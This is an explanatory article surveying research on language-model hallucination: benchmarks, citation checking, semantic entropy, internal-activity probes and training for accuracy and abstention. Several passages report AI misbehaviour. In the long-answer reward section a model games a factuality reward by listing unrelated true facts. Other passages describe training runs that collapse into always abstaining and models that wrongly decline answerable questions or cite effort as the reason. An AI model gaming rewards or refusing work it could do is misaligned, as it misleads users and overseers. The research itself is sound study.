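Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test assistants on harder questions and to read the sources they cite. It has 950 starting questions in four fields:

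- 250 legal questions, of which 200 come from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2025 study of commercial legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues.
- 250 questions about research, based on papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers are well known, with more than 1,000 citations, and half are obscure, with 5 to 30.
- 250 questions about medical guidelines, such as those that Britain's NICE issues.
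- 200 requests for code in Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

After each of the first two answers, another language model generates a follow-up question as the user, so every conversation has three rounds. In the three fields other than coding, the assistant must cite a source for each factual claim. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 starting questions in each of these three fields and checked up to five claims per answer.

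A grading system built on GPT-5-mini checks each claim. It runs up to five rounds of searches, opens web pages and PDFs, and picks out the most relevant parts. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. For code, the system grades the answer as a whole, and counts it as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

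Only two models took the test both with and without search. These are their hallucination rates:

| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
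| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search helped both models overall, and by a wide margin on research and medicine. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Opus did slightly worse on coding, but both differences are small enough to be chance. The legal figures come from only 100 conversations per model. Even without search, GPT-5.2's legal score varied with how long it reasoned, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

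A rate of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of the statements were false, because a true statement fails if it cites the wrong source. A claim also fails if the source supports only part of it or the citation gives the wrong year, but the test ignores any claim without a citation. The grader makes mistakes too. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human readers 97% of the time on whether the reference was right, and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

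HalluHard's legal results aren't directly comparable with UNC Law Library's similar-looking figure of 17% to 33% for specialised legal tools, because HalluHard counts individual claims over three rounds of questions.

### Real source, unsupported claim

In an example on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, an assistant recommends the SimpleQA test, cites the paper that introduced it, and adds that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the claim is wrong because the paper's criteria require questions whose answers don't change over time, and a reader would have to open the paper to find that out.

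For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that rate from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose reference was correct but didn't support them.

| Model, research questions | Wrong reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
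| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both GPT-5.2 and Opus. It did almost nothing else for GPT-5.2, and close to half of that model's claims still cited a real paper that didn't support them. For Opus, search also halved the unsupported claims.

The difference may have more to do with what the models cited than with how carefully they read. GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, many of which are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links their searches returned. A model that couldn't open a paper may have seen only the title and abstract and filled in the details itself. Opus more often cited encyclopedias, which are easier to open and to report correctly. If so, a better tool for reading PDFs would fix some of these errors without any change to the model, and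 Opus scored better partly because it relied on less specialised sources.

These results suggest that counts of nonexistent references, like the ones from scientific papers, will become a poorer guide to accuracy as more people use assistants with search. Search first removes the fakes that are easiest to catch. The remaining errors take much longer to check. The two human readers needed around 10 hours for their 120 or so claims because they had to understand each paper before they could judge what the assistant had said about it.

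### Does a model that can search still need to remember?

If search raises a model's accuracy on factual questions from 49% to 95%, developers might reasonably stop worrying about which facts are stored in the model. They could build a smaller model that is good at understanding text and have it look up facts it lacks. This would also avoid the minimum error rate in Kalai and colleagues' theorem.

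Looking up every claim in a single answer is more practical than is usually assumed. The answers that Fan and colleagues used to test their grader contained about 12 claims each. With up to five rounds of searching per claim, one answer could need about 60 rounds, but the search fees for ten answers came to only about 11 cents. Running the model that reads the results costs more, and the user has to wait, but a developer could afford to do this for questions about medicine or law.

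The reply is stronger for an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself. An agent that writes software or prepares a tax return makes many small assumptions, such as what a spreadsheet column means or what order a function expects its inputs in. It acts on most of them without stating them, so there is no statement to look up.

A model also has to recognize when it needs to search, and models are worst at this where their knowledge is patchy. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and papers and others about invented ones. The models abstained fairly often on the invented items but were more likely to make up answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that the models had seen just enough about the obscure items in training to prompt a guess. Similarly, names that Claude only half knew switched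 off its default of declining to answer. A model confident enough to guess may also be confident enough not to search, although the test didn't examine that.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowledge helps a model recognise a bad document. GPT-OSS 120B had a lot of medical knowledge, and more than half of its answers to medical questions stayed right despite misleading passages. Gemini had slightly more knowledge, but fewer than a fifth of its answers stayed right.

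Search therefore reduces how many facts a model has to store, especially rare and recent ones, but the model still depends on its memory for whatever it doesn't look up. Mistakes from memory can persist through a conversation. Across seven models answering research questions without search, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later, because each new answer builds on the ones before it. In coding, by contrast, hallucinations became less common in later rounds as users moved from broad requests to fixing particular functions.

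## Can answers be checked before they reach the user?

A careful reader could find many of the mistakes that remain after a search, such as a real paper cited for something it doesn't say. A developer can check for these mistakes automatically before the user sees the answer. The developer can compare each claim with a source, ask the model the same question several times to see whether its answers agree, or look for signs of error in the model's internal activity.

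### Checking each claim against a source

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure that most claim checkers still follow. They split an answer into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The score of an answer y is the share of its facts that a chosen source supports:

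f(y) = (1/|A|) · Σ 1[C supports a]

Here A is the list of facts in the answer, C is the source, and the bracket is 1 if C supports fact a and 0 otherwise.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers about $4 per biography to check the facts against Wikipedia. The freelancers found support for 58.3% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies. The researchers then automated the work, using one model to split the text into individual facts, a search tool to find Wikipedia passages, and another model to judge each fact. The best versions came within 2 percentage points of the human scores.

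That accuracy applies to averages. If a checker accepts ten false facts and rejects ten true ones, the average is still exactly right. An accurate average is enough for ranking models, but not for deciding whether to show a user a particular sentence.

SAFE, a 2024 method, searches the web instead of relying on Wikipedia. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE agreed with human judges on 84.5% of individual facts and FActScore on 70.0%, but SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost 49 cents per answer. The paper's own method, which makes one search per fact instead of SAFE's five, reached 89.3% agreement and was more than four times as fast. *VeriFastScore* (2025) describes a model that extracts and judges all the claims in a single pass. Its scores for 12 language models correlated at 0.94 with those of a slower checker, though this again tests averages.

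Splitting an answer into separate claims introduces few errors. When two researchers read 410 extracted claims for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), they found one that misreported the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text.

Judging the claims is harder. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole and breaks up only complicated ones, which takes about 21 searches per answer, compared with 94 for SAFE. In a test on 5,020 sentences from long answers, with GPT-5.1 as the judge, it caught 79.8% of the unsupported sentences but also rejected a third of the supported ones. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, it rejected 13.5% of the supported sentences but caught 56.1% of the unsupported ones. Because most of the sentences were supported, GPT-5.1 judged fewer sentences correctly overall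 (69.5%, compared with 80.6% for GPT-4o-mini).

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A checker may fail to find the evidence it needs, or find it and reach the wrong verdict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these failures by giving a small open model 293 claims and collections of text so small that almost any search would find the right passages. The checker answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence clearly supported or refuted, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them.

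One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The checker found a sentence saying that the holiday does honour them, and the model's written reasoning correctly concluded that the claim was false. But the model then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, a safeguard changed it to "not enough information".

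Finding evidence in realistic collections was also a problem. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points when the researchers used the full sources, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, and more elaborate searching didn't recover the loss. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) similarly reports that giving checkers the correct evidence instead of what they had retrieved raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points.

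The sources cited in court filings can be hard to get, which makes the filings hard to check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and added case summaries written by language models. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors from memory and 84.4% when it could search, using about 15 steps per excerpt. However, only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were errors. Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.8, was correct in 76.1% of its flags but found only 62.8% of the errors.

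Some false alarms involved real cases missing from CourtListener, a free database. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of citations to these cases as errors, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 also found only about half of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of rulings often lack the official page numbers.

A claim checker can't correct errors in its source. If it had used the Reddit joke as evidence, it would have passed the advice to put glue on pizza. It also doesn't detect omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. An accurate answer about bromide that left out the danger of eating it would also pass.

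### Asking the same question several times

If a model has no firm basis for an answer, it may give a different one each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this variation to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in generation.

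Their method has three steps. The model answers the question ten times. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. Finally, the method measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) · ln P(c|x)

Here x is the question, c is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(c|x) is the probability that the model gives an answer from that group. In the simplest version, P(c|x) is the share of sampled answers that fall in the group.

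For example, the cancer drug sotorasib targets a form of the protein KRAS called G12C, but a model may name another form, G12D. If six of ten answers are G12C and four are G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, and 2.30 if each means something different. Answers are grouped by meaning because ten correct answers in ten different wordings would otherwise also score 2.30.

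Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across six open models and five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for a version that ignored meaning.

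Sampling multiplies the compute needed for an answer by five to ten. Long answers need more work, because each claim must be turned into a question for the model to answer again. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested applies the same idea with less compute, by having the model abstain if two of its answers disagree.

Semantic entropy can't detect a falsehood that the model repeats consistently. The assistant with old training data would name Tokyo as the latest Olympic host ten times out of ten and score 0. A model that had learned a popular myth would also score 0 if it repeated the myth every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors. The method can also raise false alarms over differences that don't matter. When a model gave the launch of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, the method treated these as conflicting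 answers.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that estimates the risk of error from a model's internal activity. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to recognise invented names, dates and citations. For each piece of text, the basic probe calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is a list of numbers describing the activity in one layer of the network, and w and b are values learned from labelled examples. The function σ turns the result into a probability. The risk score for a whole name or date is the highest p among its pieces.

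Obeso and colleagues got the labels by having Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and other details in thousands of long answers. They then tested the probes on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the basic probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for an adapted form of semantic entropy. A version of the probe that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of the correct items, this version caught 72% of the invented ones.

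Probes are also fast. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), they took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.33 seconds. A probe can therefore run as the model writes and stop a doubtful answer before it is complete.

Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, so the researchers don't consider the probes ready for use in products. The system that labelled the training data also made mistakes. In a test with planted errors, it found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unaltered items. The probes may also miss false relationships between real things, such as a real judge credited with a ruling that a colleague wrote.

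Outsiders can't read the internal activity of closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) got around this by having a second, open model read the source documents, the question and the finished answer, and attaching the probe to that model. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, the probes' AUC was between 0.879 and 0.894, and each check took 60 to 198 milliseconds. The probes detect answers that are unfaithful to the documents, so an answer that faithfully repeats a false document would probably pass.

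In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) give reasons to distrust high scores in this field. Four of the six test sets they examined put the correct answer in the prompt. On one of these, a simple comparison of wording scored 0.98 without any access to the model. Probes trained on labelled examples still scored about 0.91 on a set without this flaw. But on RAGTruth, where Rathmayr and colleagues had succeeded, none of 22 methods did significantly better than chance.

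The amount of training data may explain the conflict. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth answers in total, while Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090. The probes also differed in design, and nobody has yet repeated both experiments under the same conditions.

### Can a model check its own work?

The simplest check is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Min and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT, which, without a source to consult, labeled as true 90.1% of the claims in biographies it had written. Human checkers had found support for only 58.3%.

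Farquhar and colleagues tested a more careful version, in which the model saw several alternative answers before judging its main one. Its AUC was 0.698, well below that of semantic entropy. Rathmayr and colleagues asked their four reading models directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, and got AUCs from 0.418 to 0.728, although probes on the same models did much better. They used a single untuned prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap. Still, the result fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding on abstention, that a model's internal activity contained more useful information than its decision reflected.

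*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a possible safeguard called chain-of-verification, in which a model checks its facts before finalising an answer. This may help when the model has stored a fact but failed to recall it the first time, but checking from memory can't supply a fact it never learned. GPT-5 did better on legal citations when it could search, which suggests that a self-check is more useful when the model has access to sources.

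### How many warnings are right?

Even a fairly accurate checker raises many false alarms when most claims are true. If 50 of 1,000 claims are false, a checker that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones will flag 40 false claims and 95 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
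| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct. If half of the claims were false, about 89% of the same checker's flags would be correct. Tests with equal numbers of true and false claims therefore make warnings look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. A 5% error rate is realistic for some tasks. Liu and colleagues found that 6.57% of the case citations GPT-5.1 produced in legal documents were hallucinated.

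The checker in the example is still useful. If the developer removes every flagged claim, the share of false claims falls from 5% to 1.2%, but a tenth of the true claims are removed too. The developer could instead send only the 135 flagged claims to a slower check. If that check is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, it will confirm about 42 flags, 32 of them correctly. More than three-quarters of the remaining warnings would then be right, but 18 false claims would get through instead of 10. Two checkers that rely on the same source or similar models would probably share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

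Commercial checkers face the same problem. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system their company sells, which combines the judgements of three models. They tested it on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. On average, it accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, about level with the best published systems. In the RAGTruth part of the test, only 1,269 of 16,371 claims were unsupported. The system caught about 1,150 of these but also flagged about 2,280 supported claims, so only a third of its flags were right. One of the three models alone caught about 95 fewer errors but raised half as many false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson warn that false alarms waste experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

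They say their product normally also searches the web and public records, and gives users a report with the passages behind each verdict. They switched the search off for the test, so the results don't show how well the full product works. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has released a model called Decider that can judge claims in a similar way, but the release doesn't show whether the company uses it to check its own answers. Little is public about which factual checks the major assistants run before an answer appears.

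## Can a model be trained to be accurate and to admit ignorance?

Checking answers after a model has written them leaves the model as error-prone as before. Developers can instead use checkers during training to reward answers with fewer false claims. False answers may then become rarer because the model gets more questions right, or only because it answers fewer of them. Distinguishing the two requires measuring how correct answers, false answers and abstentions each change.

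### Ranking answers by accuracy

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used direct preference optimisation, but chose the preferred replies with a fact checker, FActScore. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. FActScore checked each reply's facts against Wikipedia, and in each pair of replies to the same request, the one with the higher share of correct facts was preferred. Ten biographies of one person give up to 45 pairs.

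The researchers then tested Llama 2 on biographies of people who weren't in the training data. False facts per biography fell to 2.0, from 5.2 with supervised fine-tuning alone, and correct facts rose from 12.2 to 17.1. In medical answers, false facts fell from 6.8 to 3.5 and correct ones rose slightly, from 11.8 to 12.5. Meta's own assistant, built on the same model, put more correct facts in its biographies (19.0) but also three times as many false ones (6.4).

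A second version of the method did not need Wikipedia. It asked a model about each fact 20 times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the truth score. This also reduced false facts in biographies to about 2, but correct facts fell slightly, to 11.3. Like semantic entropy, it misses myths that the model repeats every time, because they get a perfect score.

### When better examples make a model worse

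Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found that the source of the training answers matters as much as their accuracy. They had a small Llama 2 model write biographies with retrieved documents, which raised the share of correct facts from 39% to 55%. They then trained the model, without giving it the documents, to prefer these biographies to those it wrote from memory, and its accuracy fell to 23.5%. When they instead trained it on pairs of biographies that were both written from memory and ranked by FActScore, its accuracy was 41.6%.

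This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding about fine-tuning on new information, since the documents probably contained facts the model didn't know. Human-written examples can have the same effect. Lin and colleagues put the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 through ordinary post-training and counted the facts in its biographies at each stage:

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Correct facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|
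| Base model, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Fine-tuned on human replies | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Then trained on preferences | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| FLAME, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 |

The preferences came from the model's own ratings of how well a reply followed instructions, and these were higher for long, detailed replies. Each stage therefore added correct facts but more false ones.

FLAME separates requests that need facts, such as a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For factual requests, it replaces human-written replies with the model's own and adds preference pairs ranked by accuracy. This removed 6.5 false facts per biography without losing correct ones, and a judging model preferred FLAME's replies to the ordinary version's 51.2% of the time. Training on accuracy pairs alone reduced false facts further, to 23.9 per biography,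 but the judging model preferred that model's replies only 40.8% of the time. FLAME's biographies still contained twice as many false facts as the base model's, partly because they were longer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) attributes some confident errors to preference training itself. The usual method keeps pushing the probabilities of the preferred and rejected replies apart, however far apart they already are. Limiting this push removed up to 850 (35.3%) of the errors made with at least 95% confidence across 22,267 questions. Some of those answers may still be wrong, but with lower confidence.

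### Rewarding "I don't know"

A more direct approach uses the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests as a reward in training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the average for that question more likely.

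The average is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the size of the group. If two of eight answers are right, five are wrong and one is an abstention, the average is −3/8. The abstention scores 0, which is above the average, so it becomes more likely, though the right answers gain more. With five right and two wrong, the average is +3/8 and the abstention becomes less likely.

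Wei and colleagues trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. These are the average results for Llama 3.1 8B, with abstentions calculated as the remainder:

| Training and setting | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, from memory | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers, from memory | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthRL, from memory | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
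| None, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Rewarded only for correct answers, with documents | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL, with documents | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When the models answered from memory, the whole improvement came from abstention, and correct answers fell slightly. When given documents, the Llama model also got more questions right, but a Qwen model of similar size didn't (38.6% before and 37.6% after). Compared with training for correctness alone, TruthRL lowered Llama's rate of correct answers with documents by 7.8 percentage points and its rate of false answers by 28.9 points. Most people asking about medicine would accept that tradeoff, though someone brainstorming for a pub quiz might not.

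TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of a set of questions that almost no version of the model could answer, so its abstentions weren't random. The result depends on the reward for abstaining, however. When Wei and colleagues gave half a point for it, false answers on the training benchmark fell from 19.4% to 15.8%, but correct ones also fell, from 56.6% to 50.5%.

*KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards like these can fail altogether. Early in training, when most answers are wrong, abstaining is an easy way to score above average. If the model starts to abstain every time, all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so the model stops learning. Wei and colleagues didn't see this collapse, so it probably depends on the model and the settings.

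A penalty can also discourage answers that would have been right. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a penalty of 1 point reduced a model's wrong answers to one logic puzzle from 62.5% to 4.7%, but the model also abstained on some puzzles that versions with lower penalties often solved. Its explanations didn't show which abstentions were justified. In 59% of a sample of 44, the model cited a lack of time or the effort involved, and it did so about as often when abstaining avoided an error as when it gave up a likely right answer.

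### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead always answer and state how confident it is, leaving the user or another program to decide what to trust. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method they call RLCR. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 1 − 0.01, or 0.99, and a wrong one costs 0.81.

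If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. If it reports 90% or 30% confidence instead, it earns 0.27. The best policy is therefore to report the true probability. The p² term also rewards choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate point for correctness, a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence.

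This reward is closely related to rewards for abstention. Suppose a program shows the user only answers whose stated confidence exceeds some threshold t, and scores each answer shown 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the RLCR reward. So one training run can prepare a model both for users who want only high-confidence answers and for users who accept less certain ones.

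Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for the model trained on correctness alone, but its calibration error was 0.03 rather than 0.37. It had no option to abstain and still gave false answers to 37.9% of the questions, but users could better tell which answers were doubtful.

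The method doesn't always work. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a similar reward. After 437 steps, the model's average stated confidence was still about 92%, while its accuracy had varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune these runs. Supervised fine-tuning then reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

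### Rewards for long answers

A short answer is right or wrong, but a biography may contain 30 claims. Rewards for correct mathematics and code don't seem to make long answers much more accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found web support for 44.7% of the claims in long answers by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, and 55.0% of those by DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without that training.

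They therefore checked each claim against web search results during training and used this reward:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · ln(1 + F) + μ · B

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search supports. B is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality. The extra 1 in the first term's denominator lowers the score of very short answers, so an answer with one correct claim scores 0.5 on that term, while one with ten correct claims scores 0.91.

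The other terms are there because models find ways to earn the reward without being useful. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B show the same problem on average across six sets of questions:

| Reward | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
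|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy only | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding accuracy and detail produced the best factuality scores, but the judge preferred those answers least. When the reward used the quality term instead of the detail term, unsupported claims still halved, supported ones rose by 23%, and the judge slightly preferred the results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues didn't have people check the facts, so some of the gain could reflect quirks of the automatic checker.

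*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a much blunter reward. A verifying model compares the whole answer with web pages collected in advance, and the answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts them and 0 otherwise. An admission of ignorance also earns 1. The easiest way to maximise this reward would be to say almost nothing, so training also penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour. When the researchers made that penalty too weak, the answers became short and uninformative.

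Training with a suitable penalty cut the number of claims in Qwen3 8B's biographies from 30.0 to 13.6 but hardly changed the number of correct ones (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the model had mostly learned what to leave out. On PopQA, a set of short questions, many about obscure subjects, false answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% and abstentions rose from about 8% to 55.2%. Correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, the model was about as accurate as before training (20.6% versus 20.2%), so it had neither gained nor lost knowledge.

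The model's score on a standard test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 54.7 to 53.9. The score of a version trained on the share of supported claims fell to 42.2.

*Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, suggests that some methods lose so much helpfulness because they treat truthfulness and helpfulness as always in conflict or always in agreement. The paper finds that the two agree on most training examples and conflict on a small subset. For example, a clear, correct explanation is both truthful and helpful, but when the model lacks the answer, a confident guess may look more helpful than admitting ignorance. The paper's method detects these conflicts and adjusts the strength of training for each example. The paper reports consistent gains in truthfulness and a better balance with helpfulness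 than rival methods, though the gains in truthfulness could come partly from the model declining to answer more often.

### Do the gains carry over to new subjects?

Tian and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of request, so their results are weak evidence about other subjects. TruthRL provides better evidence, because it trained a model on questions from one benchmark and tested it on others. On multi-step questions answered from memory, training cut false answers from 64.7% to 16.0%. Correct answers also fell, from 10.5% to 8.2%, and the model abstained on the rest. On school mathematics, correct answers rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and abstentions stayed below 3%.

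A simpler method failed badly on the same mathematics problems. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and, when none was correct, fine-tuned the model to reply "I don't know". The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, while the original could solve 83.0%. It had learned to say "I don't know" even to many problems that the original could solve.

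Calibration carries over less completely. On six sets of questions unlike its training data, the RLCR model had an average calibration error of 0.21, much lower than the base model's 0.40 or the 0.46 of a model trained on correctness alone. But stated confidence that is off by an average of 21 percentage points is a poor guide for a patient or a lawyer. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

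Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and questions that are easy to grade. Few tested advice that depends on a person's circumstances, where the model may not notice that it lacks a relevant fact.

### Do tests and users punish a model that abstains?

Ordinary tests count only correct answers, so they favor a model that guesses over one that admits ignorance. When given documents, TruthRL answers 44.4% of questions correctly, while the version that always guesses answers 52.2% correctly. With a 1-point deduction for each wrong answer, TruthRL scores 25.6 out of 100 and the guessing version scores 4.5.

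But some abstentions should be penalized. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* that the largest Llama 3.1 model had the lowest hallucination rate on one *HalluLens* test, counting only the questions it attempted, yet wrongly declined 56.8% of those it should have answered. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test that removed the "Unknown" option from questions on which models had chosen it. The models then got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper calls such abstention a bias, though whether it is a mistake depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

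Nahar and colleagues tested what users prefer by showing 599 Americans 18 everyday questions each, with true answers, false answers and, for most groups, two or four replies of "I'm unable to answer that question". Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. They preferred true answers to false ones and false answers to abstentions, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Abstentions without a reason scored about 1.2. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when participants saw two abstentions, but made no significant difference when they saw four.

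Participants also didn't trust the system more for abstaining, rating its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered. If a developer used ratings like these in preference training, the model would learn to guess.

But abstaining lowered average satisfaction only slightly, from 3.38 for the system that never abstained to 3.21 for the one that abstained twice and gave reasons. The participants also had nothing to lose by accepting a false answer, unlike the parent who needs the right dose of fever medicine.

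## Does training for harmlessness make a model more accurate?

Rewarding a model for accuracy takes fact checkers, suitable questions and careful tuning. Developers could skip much of this work if training a model to avoid harm also taught it to avoid falsehoods. Early results gave some reason for hope, because the first assistants trained on human feedback did better than earlier models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

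### Early gains on TruthfulQA

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on example replies and rankings from about 40 contractors. Human graders rated its TruthfulQA answers both truthful and informative slightly more often than GPT-3's, except for the smallest version, which did slightly worse. InstructGPT also invented fewer facts in tasks such as summarising, where the information should come from the prompt.

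A later appendix to *TruthfulQA* (2021) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored considerably higher than GPT-3, and that their largest versions no longer did worse than smaller ones. The models were still far below the human score of 95%. A simple extrapolation put InstructGPT at only 48% even with 10²⁰ parameters.

Harmlessness data probably did not produce these gains. When its goals conflicted, OpenAI put helpfulness first during training and prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. The Anthropic models came from the 2021 paper by Askell and colleagues and predate the company's harmlessness comparisons.

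Anthropic's next models became somewhat more honest. Bai and colleagues suggest this happened because they had told the workers who compared replies that "lying isn't helpful". That instruction concerns honesty directly, so the improvement is weak evidence that learning to avoid harm makes a model more honest.

The instruction also had limits, because the workers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Evans and colleagues had warned in 2021 that people may miss falsehoods in complicated statements.

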